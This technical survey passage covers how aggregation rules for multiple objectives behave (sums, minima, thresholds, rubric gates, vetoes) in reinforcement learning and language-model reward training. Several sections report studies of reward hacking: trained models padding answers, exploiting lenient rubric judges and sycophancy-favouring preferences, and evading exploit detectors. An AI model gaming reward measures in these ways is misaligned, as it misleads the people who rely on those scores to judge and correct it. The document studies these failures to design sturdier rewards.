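One argument for balancing rules is that they keep any single measure from being optimised so hard that it stops tracking what it is meant to measure. This should hold if the measures are largely uncorrelated and the rule lets none of them dominate. Researchers have used this argument to motivate such rules but have left testing it to later work.

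The robot example supports part of the argument. Suppose the robot has 10 units of effort and can game only some of its measures, with each unit spent gaming a measure still adding 4 points to it. The table compares the true values that result when the robot maximises the sum of the measures and when it maximises their minimum.

| Measures it can game | Maximising the sum | Maximising the minimum |
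|---|---|---|
| Only the first | (8, 8, 3) | (8, 10.2, 10.2) |
| Only the third | (8, 8, 3) | (11.9, 11.9, 3) |
| All three | (8, 8, 3) | (8, 8, 3) |

Under a sum, the robot spends all its effort gaming one faulty measure, because gaming always adds 4 to the reward and honest work adds 1. Under a minimum, raising the faulty measure above the others doesn't increase the reward, so the robot soon has to do honest work on the other objectives. It spends only about 0.6 units on gaming in the first row and 2.2 in the second. But in the second row, the objective that maximin was supposed to protect stays at 3. The minimum doesn't help when all the measures are easy to game.

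The argument therefore holds only if most of the measures are hard to game. If a trick adds less than 1 to a measure per unit of effort, the robot does better by working honestly. Adding objectives doesn't change that comparison. With ten measures at equal scores, a unit of effort raises the minimum by 0.4 if the robot games them and by 0.1 if it works honestly, the same four-to-one ratio as with one measure.

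The argument also assumes that the flaws are independent. Suppose a confident tone makes a judge overrate an answer's accuracy, relevance and clarity. If the three scores start equal and each trick takes one unit of effort, three separate tricks that each add 4 points to a different score raise the minimum by 4/3 per unit of effort. A single trick that adds 4 points to all three scores raises it by 4. Maximising the minimum therefore steers training towards flaws that all the measures share, and adding measures increases the advantage of exploiting a shared flaw over separate ones.

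In the closest experiment to a test of minima over different objectives, Williams found that a minimum and a weighted sum gave similar results. This is weak evidence against the argument, because all 12 preference models learned from the judgements of one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and could easily share its mistakes. Williams also fitted the weights of the weighted sum to human preference data. The principle against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) received a negative weight, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A minimum can't pick up this flaw from the data because it has no fitted weights. The designer could also avoid the flaw in a weighted sum by setting the weight by hand.

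### The lowest of several reward models

Taking the minimum of several scores guards against overestimates when all the scores measure the same thing. Suppose five reward models each predict how much people would like an answer. If at least one model rates a bad answer correctly, the minimum is no higher than that rating, even if the others overrate it. This protection is lost when the scores measure different objectives, because an accurate cleaning score does not correct an inflated safety score.

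If each of the five models had an independent 20% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five would overrate about one bad answer in 3,000. A search through 12,500 bad answers would still find about four that all five overrated.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this use of the minimum in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, varying only the random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised answers using either best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers (up to 12,500) and returns the one with the highest score, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the language model itself.

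Under best-of-n, the gold score didn't decline as n grew when the minimum of the five scores was used. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores gave gains of a similar size, but with noisy labels the gold score eventually started to fall. Under PPO, using the minimum alone only reduced the decline, but adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

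Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached less favourable conclusions using human preference data. They found the minimum inferior overall to the other rules they tried, though it slightly outperformed the mean for smaller reward models on a task of summarising Reddit posts. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from a single run, which made their ensembles more effective. On the summarising task, a larger reward model scored the optimised summaries higher than ordinary ones 90% of the time with the mean of an ensemble from different pretraining runs, 87.3% with the mean of an ensemble from a single run, and 85.3% on average with a single model.

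Because of the noise bias, taking the minimum penalises disagreement between the five models. If their scores for an answer are normally distributed around their mean, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below it. An answer with a mean score of 5 then gets about 4.4 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 2.7 if it is 2. If all five models overrate an answer by the same amount, the penalty does not correct the error.

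Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind in their most diverse ensembles:

- When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the number of claims that can be wrong.

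They tracked these habits with the mean, but a minimum couldn't have prevented a habit that every member rewarded. For the lists, only three of the five members produced the habit to the same extent when used alone, so a minimum might have helped.

A minimum over reward models also depends on their zero points. Reward models usually learn only which of two answers people prefer, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt leaves its training loss unchanged. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', it sets the minimum every time and the other models have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

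Ensembles did worse in a later comparison. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters against the minimum of four reward models. The gold model's score still deteriorated while the proxy score rose. They attribute this to answers unlike anything in the reward models' training data. When an answer contained only words that were plausible given that data, a reward model agreed with the gold model's preference 75.9% of the time. For other answers, which became more common during training, it agreed only 58.1% of the time, not much better than guessing.

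### Stopping where the measure fails

An agent under a threshold gets nothing for a surplus, which is bad when the surplus has value. When a measure stops tracking quality above a certain level, the same indifference is useful. Suppose true quality depends on a proxy score p as

quality = p − p²/20.

Quality rises to 5 at p = 10, then falls to 3.75 at p = 15 and 0 at p = 20. Maximising p therefore ruins the quality, but an agent with no reason to raise p above 10 can keep quality at 5.

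In 2023 Moskovitz and colleagues used this idea in a method called constrained PPO. The designer finds by experiment the point beyond which a higher score from a reward model no longer means better answers. Training then keeps the score at or below that point. If there are several reward models, each has its own limit.

A ceiling of this kind is easy to confuse with a minimum requirement, which is the more common use of thresholds in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, uses thresholds as minimum requirements on secondary objectives. Such a minimum depends on how much the owner needs, while the right ceiling depends on how far the measure can be trusted. If the owner needs a safety score of 95 but the measure tracks real safety only up to 90, no threshold can satisfy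 both, and the designer needs a better measure.

Dai and colleagues retested constrained PPO as a baseline. The constraint held the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. The proxy score alone therefore didn't show whether training had gone past the point where it helped.

The formula above doesn't show the reason, because it assigns each proxy score a single level of quality. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding points for useful content to points for padding. An answer with 10 points of content and one with 4 points of content and 6 of padding both score 10. Once the policy reaches the ceiling, nothing in the reward favours the first answer over the second, and the policy can drift between them. The designer also found the ceiling from one training run, and another run might reach the same score with more padding.

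Dai and colleagues propose limiting the answers instead of the score. During training, their method gives the lowest possible value to any word that the reward model's training data doesn't support, and leaves other words' values unchanged. The gold score rose steadily with all three reward model sizes they tried. Like Coste and colleagues' test, this one used a gold model in place of people, and a model's judgements are more consistent than human ones.

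### Gates in rubric rewards

In recent work on language models, researchers again have to choose between sums and minima when they design rubric rewards. A rubric is a checklist for a task, with criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks. The designer can instead gate several criteria, so that they count only if the answer meets all of them. A gate multiplies the marks, and when marks are 0 or 1 their product equals their minimum, so a gate is maximin applied to a single answer.

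*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared these rewards on medical questions by training a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each. Coverage is the model's score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate, physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right. A language model not used in training graded both.

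| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria behind several gates | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten gates with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten gates with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One gate for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Coverage rose under the weighted sum, but appropriateness fell by more than half. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A sum lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points. In a check on 300 cases before training, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

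Putting the same criteria behind gates, word for word, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. It also stopped rewarding answers for naming an item, which now lowered the reward by 0.3 points. It did not increase the penalty for deleting the key recommendation, which was 0.8 points, perhaps because the gates that recommendation belonged to had usually failed already. The rewritten version ends each gate with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the gate whatever else the answer contains. With these clauses, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 2.2 points.

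These results are stronger evidence against summing the gate scores than for using a strict minimum. Partial credit within each gate worked about as well as all-or-nothing marking, and so did a single overall score. Every trained model scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. The reward still adds up the gate scores, so adding material can raise it, and answers averaged 9,800 characters after training with the rewritten gates, compared with 3,000 before training. A single gate for everything removes that incentive but weakens the learning signal. With a single gate, all the sampled answers to a question received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, and such questions provide no learning signal under GRPO, the training method used.

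The effect of summing varied by subject, so a designer can't assume that a sum is always the worse choice. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

### When the judge opens the gate by mistake

Much like maximin, a gate concentrates training pressure on the weakest criterion. Suppose an answer meets three criteria independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The chance of passing all three is the product of these probabilities, so a small increase in one raises that chance by the increase times the product of the other two. This multiplier is 0.81 for the weakest criterion and 0.27 for each of the others, so training pushes three times as hard on the weakest. The answer earns the same reward whether it meets that criterion or only convinces the judge that it does.

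Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often training exploits a judge's mistakes. They trained a model against one judge and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger judges. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of their two training judges, wrongly gave credit in about 10% of its decisions on medical criteria and 20% on science criteria. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the credits the model had newly gained. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

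These experiments used weighted sums, but the most common cause of wrong credit matters more for gates. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause, and in the largest group (33%), the judge had accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. A gate fails in the same way if the judge has to apply the "all of these" condition itself, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the judge reads the whole group of criteria and returns one verdict.

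The designer could avoid the mistake by having the judge mark each criterion separately and multiplying the marks in code, but false rejections then accumulate. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer fails a gate with five criteria 14% of the time and a gate with twenty 46% of the time. This is the same noise bias that affects the minimum, here with pass/fail marks. Small gates keep it manageable, but more of the aggregation is then done by adding scores across gates.

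No arrangement of gates helps if one bias makes the judge lenient on every criterion. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge and consistently reproduced reward hacking. Using judges from different model families should make shared biases less likely, for the same reason that using different pretraining runs improved the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues.

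Two other proposals change how the criteria count without requiring an answer to meet all of them. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts each criterion's score for the criteria it depends on, so that correct dosing advice gets little credit if the answer recommends the wrong drug. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria during training, so that different criteria are optimised at different times. If the criteria have equal weights and the number left out is fixed, an answer's expected score is the same as under the full rubric. On average, the reward therefore still ranks a padded answer as highly as before, and any benefit must come from how dropout affects the course of training.

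### Vetoes for known exploits

A veto applies all-or-nothing scoring only to specific violations and leaves ordinary quality to a sum, so an answer can't make up for a violation by meeting many easy criteria. In *CARE* (2026), the judge marks some criteria that describe known ways of gaming the reward, and an answer that fails any of them gets a rubric score of zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, uses a similar veto that removes the credit for the final answer as well as for the rubric.

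Multiplying by zero works only if scores can't be negative. If a poor answer scores −1, failing the veto would raise its score to 0, and the exploit would pay. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a one-sided version that avoids this:

new reward = z − v × max(z, 0),

where z is the reward from a model of human preferences, and v is 1 if a detector finds a known exploit and 0 otherwise. With an exploit, a reward of 2 becomes 0 and a reward of −1 stays at −1. The formula amounts to clipping the reward at a threshold of zero, but only for images in which the detector has found something.

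An image without an exploit keeps its reward and gets no bonus. A bonus would give the model a new score to maximise, and it might learn to produce images that score well on the detector but that people don't like. The veto still leaves an incentive to evade detection, because an exploit worth 2 still earns 2 if the detector misses it. The veto also doesn't stop exploits that the designer hasn't thought of.

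The detector therefore has to be harder to fool than the reward it protects. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses deterministic checks where possible and, for the remaining criteria, shows the judge only the context it needs. It also handles critical violations, such as endlessly repeated text or an answer in the wrong language, separately from ordinary criteria. An ordinary program can catch both of these violations, but deciding whether a doctor's referral is clear enough still depends on a judge's opinion.

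## Training problems under thresholds and minima

Even if the rule is sound and the measures are accurate, training can fail to find the policy that ranks first. Most reinforcement learning methods build a policy one decision at a time by estimating what each action will earn from that point on. Thresholds and minima apply to totals, so the best next action can depend on what the agent has already earned, and sometimes on what happens in other episodes.

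### Why the Bellman equation fails

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action using the values of the actions that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The equation lets the agent ignore the past. If it has already earned 50, every option's total rises by 50, and the option with the highest future reward still has the highest total.

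When rewards are clipped at a threshold, the best action can depend on costs already incurred. Suppose a driver has a toll budget of 10 and ranks staying within it above enjoying the trip. From one city, a scenic road costs 6 and a dull road costs 2. A driver who has already spent 3 should take the scenic road, but one who has spent 8 should take the dull road, because the scenic road would bring the total to 14. An agent that considers only future costs takes the scenic road in both cases, since 6 and 2 are both below 10. More training won't help, because the agent stores only one value for the scenic road from that city, regardless of what the driver has spent.

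Minima cause the same problem. Suppose a robot has earned (10, 0) so far and can add either (5, 5) or (0, 8). The first option has the higher minimum future reward, 5 against 0. But the totals would be (15, 5) and (10, 8), so the second option is better.

### TLQ step by step

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ), Gábor and colleagues' 1998 algorithm, keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective. Like Skalse and colleagues' Q-value method, it filters the actions by one objective at a time, in order of priority, but at each stage it keeps the actions that tie for the highest clipped value.

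Suppose the threshold on the first objective is 5 and three actions have values of (7, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 9). The first values clip to 5, 5 and 4, so the agent rules out the third action and chooses the second, which has the higher second value of the remaining two. If the first values were 4.9, 4.8 and 4, no action would reach the threshold, and the agent would choose the first action, as it would under strict lexicographic order.

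The agent then updates its tables. In the 1998 version these hold clipped values, and each update moves an entry towards

min(τ, r + γ × best clipped value in the next state),

where "best" covers only the actions that passed the filters for higher-priority objectives. Li and Czarnecki identify several errors in this update. One is that it clips too early. Suppose the threshold is 5, and an action loses 2 now but leads to a state worth 10. Without discounting its true value is 8, which passes. But the table stores the next state's value as 5, so the agent calculates −2 + 5 = 3 and rejects the action.

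Randomness also biases the estimate downward. If an action leads to a state worth 0 half the time and 10 the other half, its average value of 5 meets a threshold of 5. But the update clips each outcome at the threshold before averaging, so the estimate settles at 2.5. That is correct if the threshold applies to each episode, but too low if it applies to the average.

Small errors in a neural network's value estimates can also push a safe action's value below the threshold. Li and Czarnecki consider a safety reward of −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of −0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula leaves a margin of (1/0.99 − 1) × 0.1, or about 0.001, and the safe action fails if the network underestimates the next state's value by more than that. They also warn that TLQ's policies can be "arbitrarily bad" even when some policy meets the threshold in every state, so the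 method suits only tasks that tolerate small local mistakes.

Their own version stores unclipped values and accepts every action whose value is within some slack of the best one. They used it to train a driving agent, with a separate learner for each objective, such as safety or obeying traffic rules. Each learner passes the next one a list of acceptable actions, so a designer can replace any learner with hand-written rules. When the agent explores for one objective, it picks at random only from the actions that the higher-priority objectives allow. This is meant to help the agent learn things it would rarely learn from random driving, such as the traffic rules at an intersection.

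The agent learned to yield and change lanes according to traffic rules, and Li and Czarnecki report that it drove just as well on a ring road it had not trained on. A variant of TLQ can therefore work on a fairly complicated task. It is less clear how much the slack contributed, because the agent also received features based on the risk from each nearby vehicle, which greatly reduced the training it needed.

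### An agent that need not arrive

Tercan and Prabhu sort tasks by when each objective rewards the agent and whether it gives the agent a reason to end the episode. An endpoint objective gives reward only when the episode ends, while a path objective also gives reward along the way. A terminating objective gives a higher score to an episode that ends than to one that continues. The table lists the cases they discuss, including experiments that Vamplew and colleagues published in 2011.

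| Objective with a threshold | Last objective | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked | Vamplew and colleagues, treasure hunt |
| Endpoint, not terminating | Any | Worked, using slack | Li and Czarnecki, driving |
| Path | Any | Failed | Vamplew and colleagues |
| Endpoint and terminating | Not terminating | Failed | Tercan and Prabhu, maze |

The path objective and the toll budget both fail because TLQ doesn't account for rewards already received. The successes are single case studies, so they don't guarantee that TLQ will work on similar tasks.

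The last row describes a common kind of task, in which the agent has to reach a goal and should take a good route. In Tercan and Prabhu's smallest maze, the goal is two squares from the start, with a bad tile in between. The direct route crosses the tile and takes two moves, while a detour around it takes four. The first objective gives a reward for reaching the goal, and the second penalises bad tiles.

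Suppose the goal reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving onto the goal is worth 1, and a move that leaves the agent one step away is worth 0.9. At the start, the direct move is therefore worth 0.9, and the first move of the detour is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. If the threshold is 1, only the final move onto the goal meets it. Everywhere else the agent takes the fastest route, so it crosses the bad tile and the second objective has no effect.

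Lowering the threshold to 0.729 permits the detour, but it also permits idling. When the agent is next to the goal, it can walk into a wall and stay where it is. That move has a Q-value of 0.9, because the agent can still step onto the goal on the next move. It passes the threshold, as does stepping onto the goal, and neither move incurs a penalty, so the two tie. The same tie recurs after each idle move, so the agent may never reach the goal. Without discounting, every action in the maze is worth 1, so the Q-values don't favor moving toward the goal from any position.

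An agent that breaks ties at random will eventually reach the goal by chance, but it never will if the second objective also gives a tiny reward for keeping still.

The rule works here if it is applied once to the whole journey. A threshold of 0.729 then selects the four-move detour, because a single wasted move would reduce the return to 0.656. TLQ fails because it applies the same threshold again in every square, to a value calculated on the assumption that the agent will stop idling.

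Slack doesn't solve the problem, because it would have to be at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 to permit the detour at the start, but less than 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to rule out idling beside the goal. Tercan and Prabhu show that no slack can do both unless the discount factor is below about 0.62, and designers usually choose values close to 1. A percentage slack fails too, because the detour requires a slack of 19%, while each wasted move lowers the discounted return by only 10%.

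Another difficulty appears in a larger maze with four rows of bad tiles, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4. Avoiding any row takes two extra moves. A sensible agent might avoid the worse rows, which are the first and last, and cross the milder ones. But a threshold low enough to allow a detour near the start is easy to meet later, so the agent avoids the milder rows too. Slack has the opposite problem. Two extra moves lower the return by 0.171 just before the last row but by only 0.074 at the start, so a slack large enough to allow the last detour also allows all the earlier ones.

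Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair TLQ by basing its updates on what the agent would do next. When they used the action the agent actually took, the policy oscillated constantly. They also tried using the acceptable action that was best for the second objective. With this change, idling is no longer valued as if the agent will finish later when it won't, but the updates can create a loop. Suppose the threshold is 0.85. While the agent plans to finish, idling for one move is worth 0.9, so idling is acceptable. Once the agent starts to idle, the value of idling falls to 0.81 and below, so idling becomes unacceptable and the agent plans to finish again. The value of idling then climbs back to 0.9. A buffer around the threshold can keep these swings from changing the agent's behaviour, but the quality of the final policy then depends on the initial Q-values.

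### Adding past rewards to the state

Including the remaining budget in the state solves the toll problem more cleanly. A driver with 7 left and a driver with 2 left are then in different states, so the table can hold a different answer for each. Tercan and Prabhu turn this into an ordinary single-reward task. When the trip ends, the agent receives the pleasure of the destination if it stayed within budget. Otherwise it receives the overspend as a negative number, multiplied by a constant λ. They prove that this reward ranks journeys in the same order as the original rule, so the usual guarantees for Q-learning apply.

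Tracking the balance enlarges the state space. If the balance can be any whole number from 0 to 10, the table needs 11 copies of every city, plus more for overspending. With two such budgets, it needs at least 121. When several objectives have thresholds, the designer also has to find out how many the agent can meet together, for example by adding one at a time and retraining. If a run fails, the designer can't easily tell whether the new threshold is unreachable or the agent needs more training.

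The proof also compares only individual journeys, so it doesn't cover policies whose journeys vary. Suppose tolls are random, and a scenic trip gives a pleasure of 10 in 90% of cases but overspends by 4 in the other 10%. With λ = 1, it earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6 on average. A dull trip that gives a pleasure of 5 and never overspends earns 5, so the agent chooses the scenic trip and risks overspending, even though avoiding that is its top priority. It would choose the dull trip only if λ were above 10. In a random environment, λ therefore works like a weight, and the designer has to choose it as carefully as one.

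### When the right choice depends on other episodes

Under the average criterion, an agent may need more information than its past rewards. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) studied this in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, using a small task called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and the agent chooses one of three ways to travel on each leg.

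| Way to travel | Chance of success | Mean time, outward | Mean time, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The agent has to complete the round trip at least 88% of the time and should be as fast as possible while meeting that requirement. The best policy is to go out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 on average. Going out indirectly and returning directly is equally reliable but takes 19.9. Flying directly both ways succeeds only 81% of the time.

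From planet B, a direct return is faster than an indirect one and has a 90% chance of success, which is above the 88% threshold. An agent that chooses its return route at B will therefore always return directly. The overall success rate then stays above 88% only if the outward flight is indirect, so the agent ends up with the slower policy. Including past rewards in the state doesn't help, because the success reward comes only at the end of the trip. Every ship that reaches B has earned 0 so far, however risky its outward flight was, and the state contains no information about the ships that never reached B.

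Ding and colleagues ran each of several methods 20 times, for 20,000 episodes per run. They tested most methods with both a constant learning rate and one that fell steadily to zero. The table lists how many runs ended with the best policy.

| Method | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with past expected rewards in the state | 1 | 0 |
| Same, with a penalty for failure | 10 | 20 |
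| Same penalty, with an extra stop on the direct outward route | 0 | – |
| Statistics from all episodes | 15 | 20 |
| Same statistics, with the times for the two legs swapped | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing a complete policy in advance | 14 | 20 |

The penalty gives the agent a record of the earlier risk. It changes the reward for a failed trip from 0 to −1, so a direct outward flight has an expected reward of −0.1 by the time the ship reaches B. The threshold on the new scale is 0.76. After a direct outward flight, a direct return scores −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, which is below the threshold, while an indirect return scores 0.9, which is above it. But when an extra stop was added between the decision to fly directly and the possible failure, the agent's record at B was zero again and no run found the best policy. A reward change that works in a small test could therefore stop working after a minor change to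 the environment.

Using statistics from all episodes worked well on the original task, but this was partly luck. When Ding and colleagues swapped the times so that the best policy was to go out indirectly and return directly, the method kept going out directly and returning indirectly. It did so in all 20 runs with a falling learning rate.

The last method treats each of the nine possible policies as a single option and learns its average result, so it doesn't decide at B in isolation. With a falling rate, it succeeded every time. It isn't practical for larger tasks because, with three actions per state, there are 59,049 policies for ten states and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

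### Noise near a threshold

Choosing complete policies in advance still failed in 6 of the 20 runs with a constant learning rate. Because that method does not base decisions on a single state, Ding and colleagues attribute these failures to noisy Q-values.

A rough calculation shows that noise in the estimates can make a policy appear to be on the wrong side of the threshold. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, each estimate is a running average that gives recent episodes the most weight. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.021. The threshold of 0.88 is less than one standard deviation below 0.90, so the best policy appears to miss the threshold about 17% of the time. A policy with a true success rate of 85% appears to meet it about 12% of the time.

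A small error usually does little harm in ordinary Q-learning, because the agent can confuse only actions with similar values, but under a threshold it can make the agent swap policies with very different results. If teleporting out and returning indirectly appears to meet the threshold, it beats the best policy on time (8.5 versus 14.5), even though it fails 15% of the time instead of 10%. In one run, a few lucky successes in a row made flying directly both ways look acceptable.

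A falling learning rate reduces noise by averaging over more and more episodes, but it can't correct a method that is converging to the wrong policy. For the first method in the table, it raised the number of runs that ended with the slower policy from 13 to all 20. A designer who saw the same result in every run might take that as evidence that training had succeeded.

Space Traders is tiny, and all its noise comes from chance events. Ding and colleagues expect noise to be a greater problem with neural networks, which add approximation error. Requiring a margin above the threshold, like the margins used for measurement error, would make an unsafe policy less likely to pass. In Space Traders, it would also reject the best policy more often, because that policy is only 0.02 above the threshold.

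### Paralysis from exploration

Under a cautious rule, the agent can also learn that doing nothing is better than finishing the task. Exploration can cause this by making a safe route look dangerous.

Suppose a robot has to make ten moves past fragile objects. During training it moves at random 10% of the time, and a quarter of those random moves break something. Its chance of getting through without damage is

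(1 − 0.1 × 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

If the safety threshold is 0.95, every route that finishes the job seems to fail, while standing in a corner scores 1. The robot stays in the corner, although it would break nothing on the route if it made no random moves. Reducing exploration to 1% would raise the route's safety score to about 0.975, which passes. But if the robot has already stopped taking the route, it may not gather enough new experience to correct its old estimate.

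Standard Q-learning avoids this error because its updates use the estimated value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Methods that learn from the actions taken, or from averages over all episodes, can suffer from it. A mild form occurred with the statistical method in Space Traders, where exploratory outward flights sometimes failed, so the agent underestimated how often its preferred policy would reach B. If that estimate were 95% instead of 100%, a direct return would appear to complete only 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of trips. The agent would then reject it as too risky, though the true figure is 90%.

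The terminal reward for the toll problem can cause paralysis even if the agent estimates risk correctly. Early in training, the agent may overspend on most trips, so it associates arriving with negative rewards, while continuing to drive carries no penalty. Tercan and Prabhu warn that the agent can get stuck avoiding every destination and may need a good exploration strategy to discover that arriving can earn a positive reward.

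To check whether the rule actually ranks inactivity first, the designer can run the rejected route many times with exploration switched off and see whether it meets the threshold.

### Adjusting the whole policy

Policy-gradient methods avoid some of these problems by changing the policy directly. They estimate how a small change to the policy's parameters would affect its total return, so they don't need a separate threshold for each state. Tercan and Prabhu built a version for thresholded lexicographic order.

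At each step, the method finds the highest-priority objective still below its threshold and calculates the direction that would improve it fastest. If that direction would harm a higher-priority objective, the method turns it to within 90° − Δ of that objective's own direction of improvement. If no direction satisfies every higher-priority objective, the method stops. Once all the thresholds are met, it improves the last objective in the same way.

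The angle Δ controls how cautious the method is. With Δ = 0, a step may run at right angles to the direction that improves safety. An infinitely small step would then leave safety unchanged, but a step of any real length can reduce it. A positive Δ tilts the step towards higher safety. The designer can also let the method ignore objectives that are already above their thresholds, so that they can fall towards those thresholds while others improve. In a small test with two mathematical functions, this raised the second function's value from −0.580 to −0.554 and lowered the first's from −0.450 to −0.496, just above its threshold of −0.5.

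Tercan and Prabhu prove that progress is steady if the objectives are smooth and concave and the steps are small enough. Reinforcement learning with a neural network seldom meets these conditions, so the experiments matter more. Tercan and Prabhu trained ten agents from different random starting points on each of two mazes where TLQ fails. In one maze, the first objective was to avoid bad tiles and the second was to finish quickly, and 7 of the 10 agents succeeded in at least 90% of test episodes. In the other, the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid bad tiles, and only 4 of the 10 agents reached that rate.

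With ten runs, the 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are wide, at about 35% to 93% for the first maze and 12% to 74% for the second. The method can find policies that TLQ can't, but a designer would have to train several agents and test each one. In one successful run on the second maze, the agent reached the goal less often for part of training. Tercan and Prabhu interpret this as the agent trying out "do nothing" policies before it learned to reach the goal while avoiding bad tiles.

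Tercan and Prabhu also tested the new method on Fruit Tree Navigation, where an agent chooses left or right five times to reach one of 32 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. All the rewards come at the end, which should suit TLQ, but it failed to find the correct fruit under the given priorities and thresholds, perhaps because there were six objectives. The new method found it with a suitable Δ but failed with Δ = 0. These results are averages of only three runs, and performance depended heavily on Δ, which the designer has to tune as well. Tercan and Prabhu used a simple training algorithm with noisy estimates, and they expect more stable algorithms to be less sensitive to Δ.

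### Recovering a maximin policy from its weights

Maximin has a further difficulty when the best policy has to mix actions. In the earlier example from Park and colleagues, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), an even mixture of the first two actions earns 15 on each objective, but a policy read off the Q-values can earn (30, 0). With a weight of w on the first objective and a discount factor of 0.9, the best weighted return is

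10 × max(3w, 3(1 − w), 1).

This is 18 at w = 0.6. Its lowest value is 15, at w = 0.5, where every mixture of the first two actions has the same weighted return.

An agent that remembered its last action could alternate, earning about 15.8 on one objective and 14.2 on the other. With a single state and no memory, an agent has to choose at random to earn close to 15 on each.

With Park and colleagues' bonus for randomness, or entropy, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. In the example, each lopsided action has a probability of

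1 / (2 + e^(−1/(2α))).

With α = 1, the agent takes each lopsided action 38% of the time and the compromise action 23% of the time, earning about 13.8 on each objective. With α = 0.1, it takes each lopsided action 49.8% of the time and earns 14.98 on each objective.

A small α gets closer to the best policy but makes the mixture more sensitive to errors. If the estimated Q-value of one lopsided action is 0.1 too high, an agent with α = 0.1 takes that action 73% of the time, and its lowest return falls to about 8. With α = 1, the lowest return is still about 13.3. The agent also has to keep choosing randomly once deployed. Many systems switch to the action with the highest Q-value after training, which would bring back the return of (30, 0).

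The full algorithm repeats two steps. It first updates the Q-values for the current weights, including the entropy bonus. It then makes 20 copies of the network, trains each briefly with slightly different weights, and fits a linear function to the results to estimate which change in the weights would lower the best weighted return. It moves the weights in that direction, so an objective that has low returns tends to gain weight.

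Park and colleagues prove that, with the entropy bonus, the best weighted return is a convex function of the weights, so the search can't get stuck in local minima above the global minimum. The proof doesn't guarantee this for the trained agent because it assumes exact Q-values, while the algorithm estimates them with a neural network and updates each copy of the network only once.

Park and colleagues' experiments are encouraging. Besides the maze and the traffic lights, they tested a conservation task in which the agent balances sea otters against their prey.

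| Method | Otters | Prey | Lowest |
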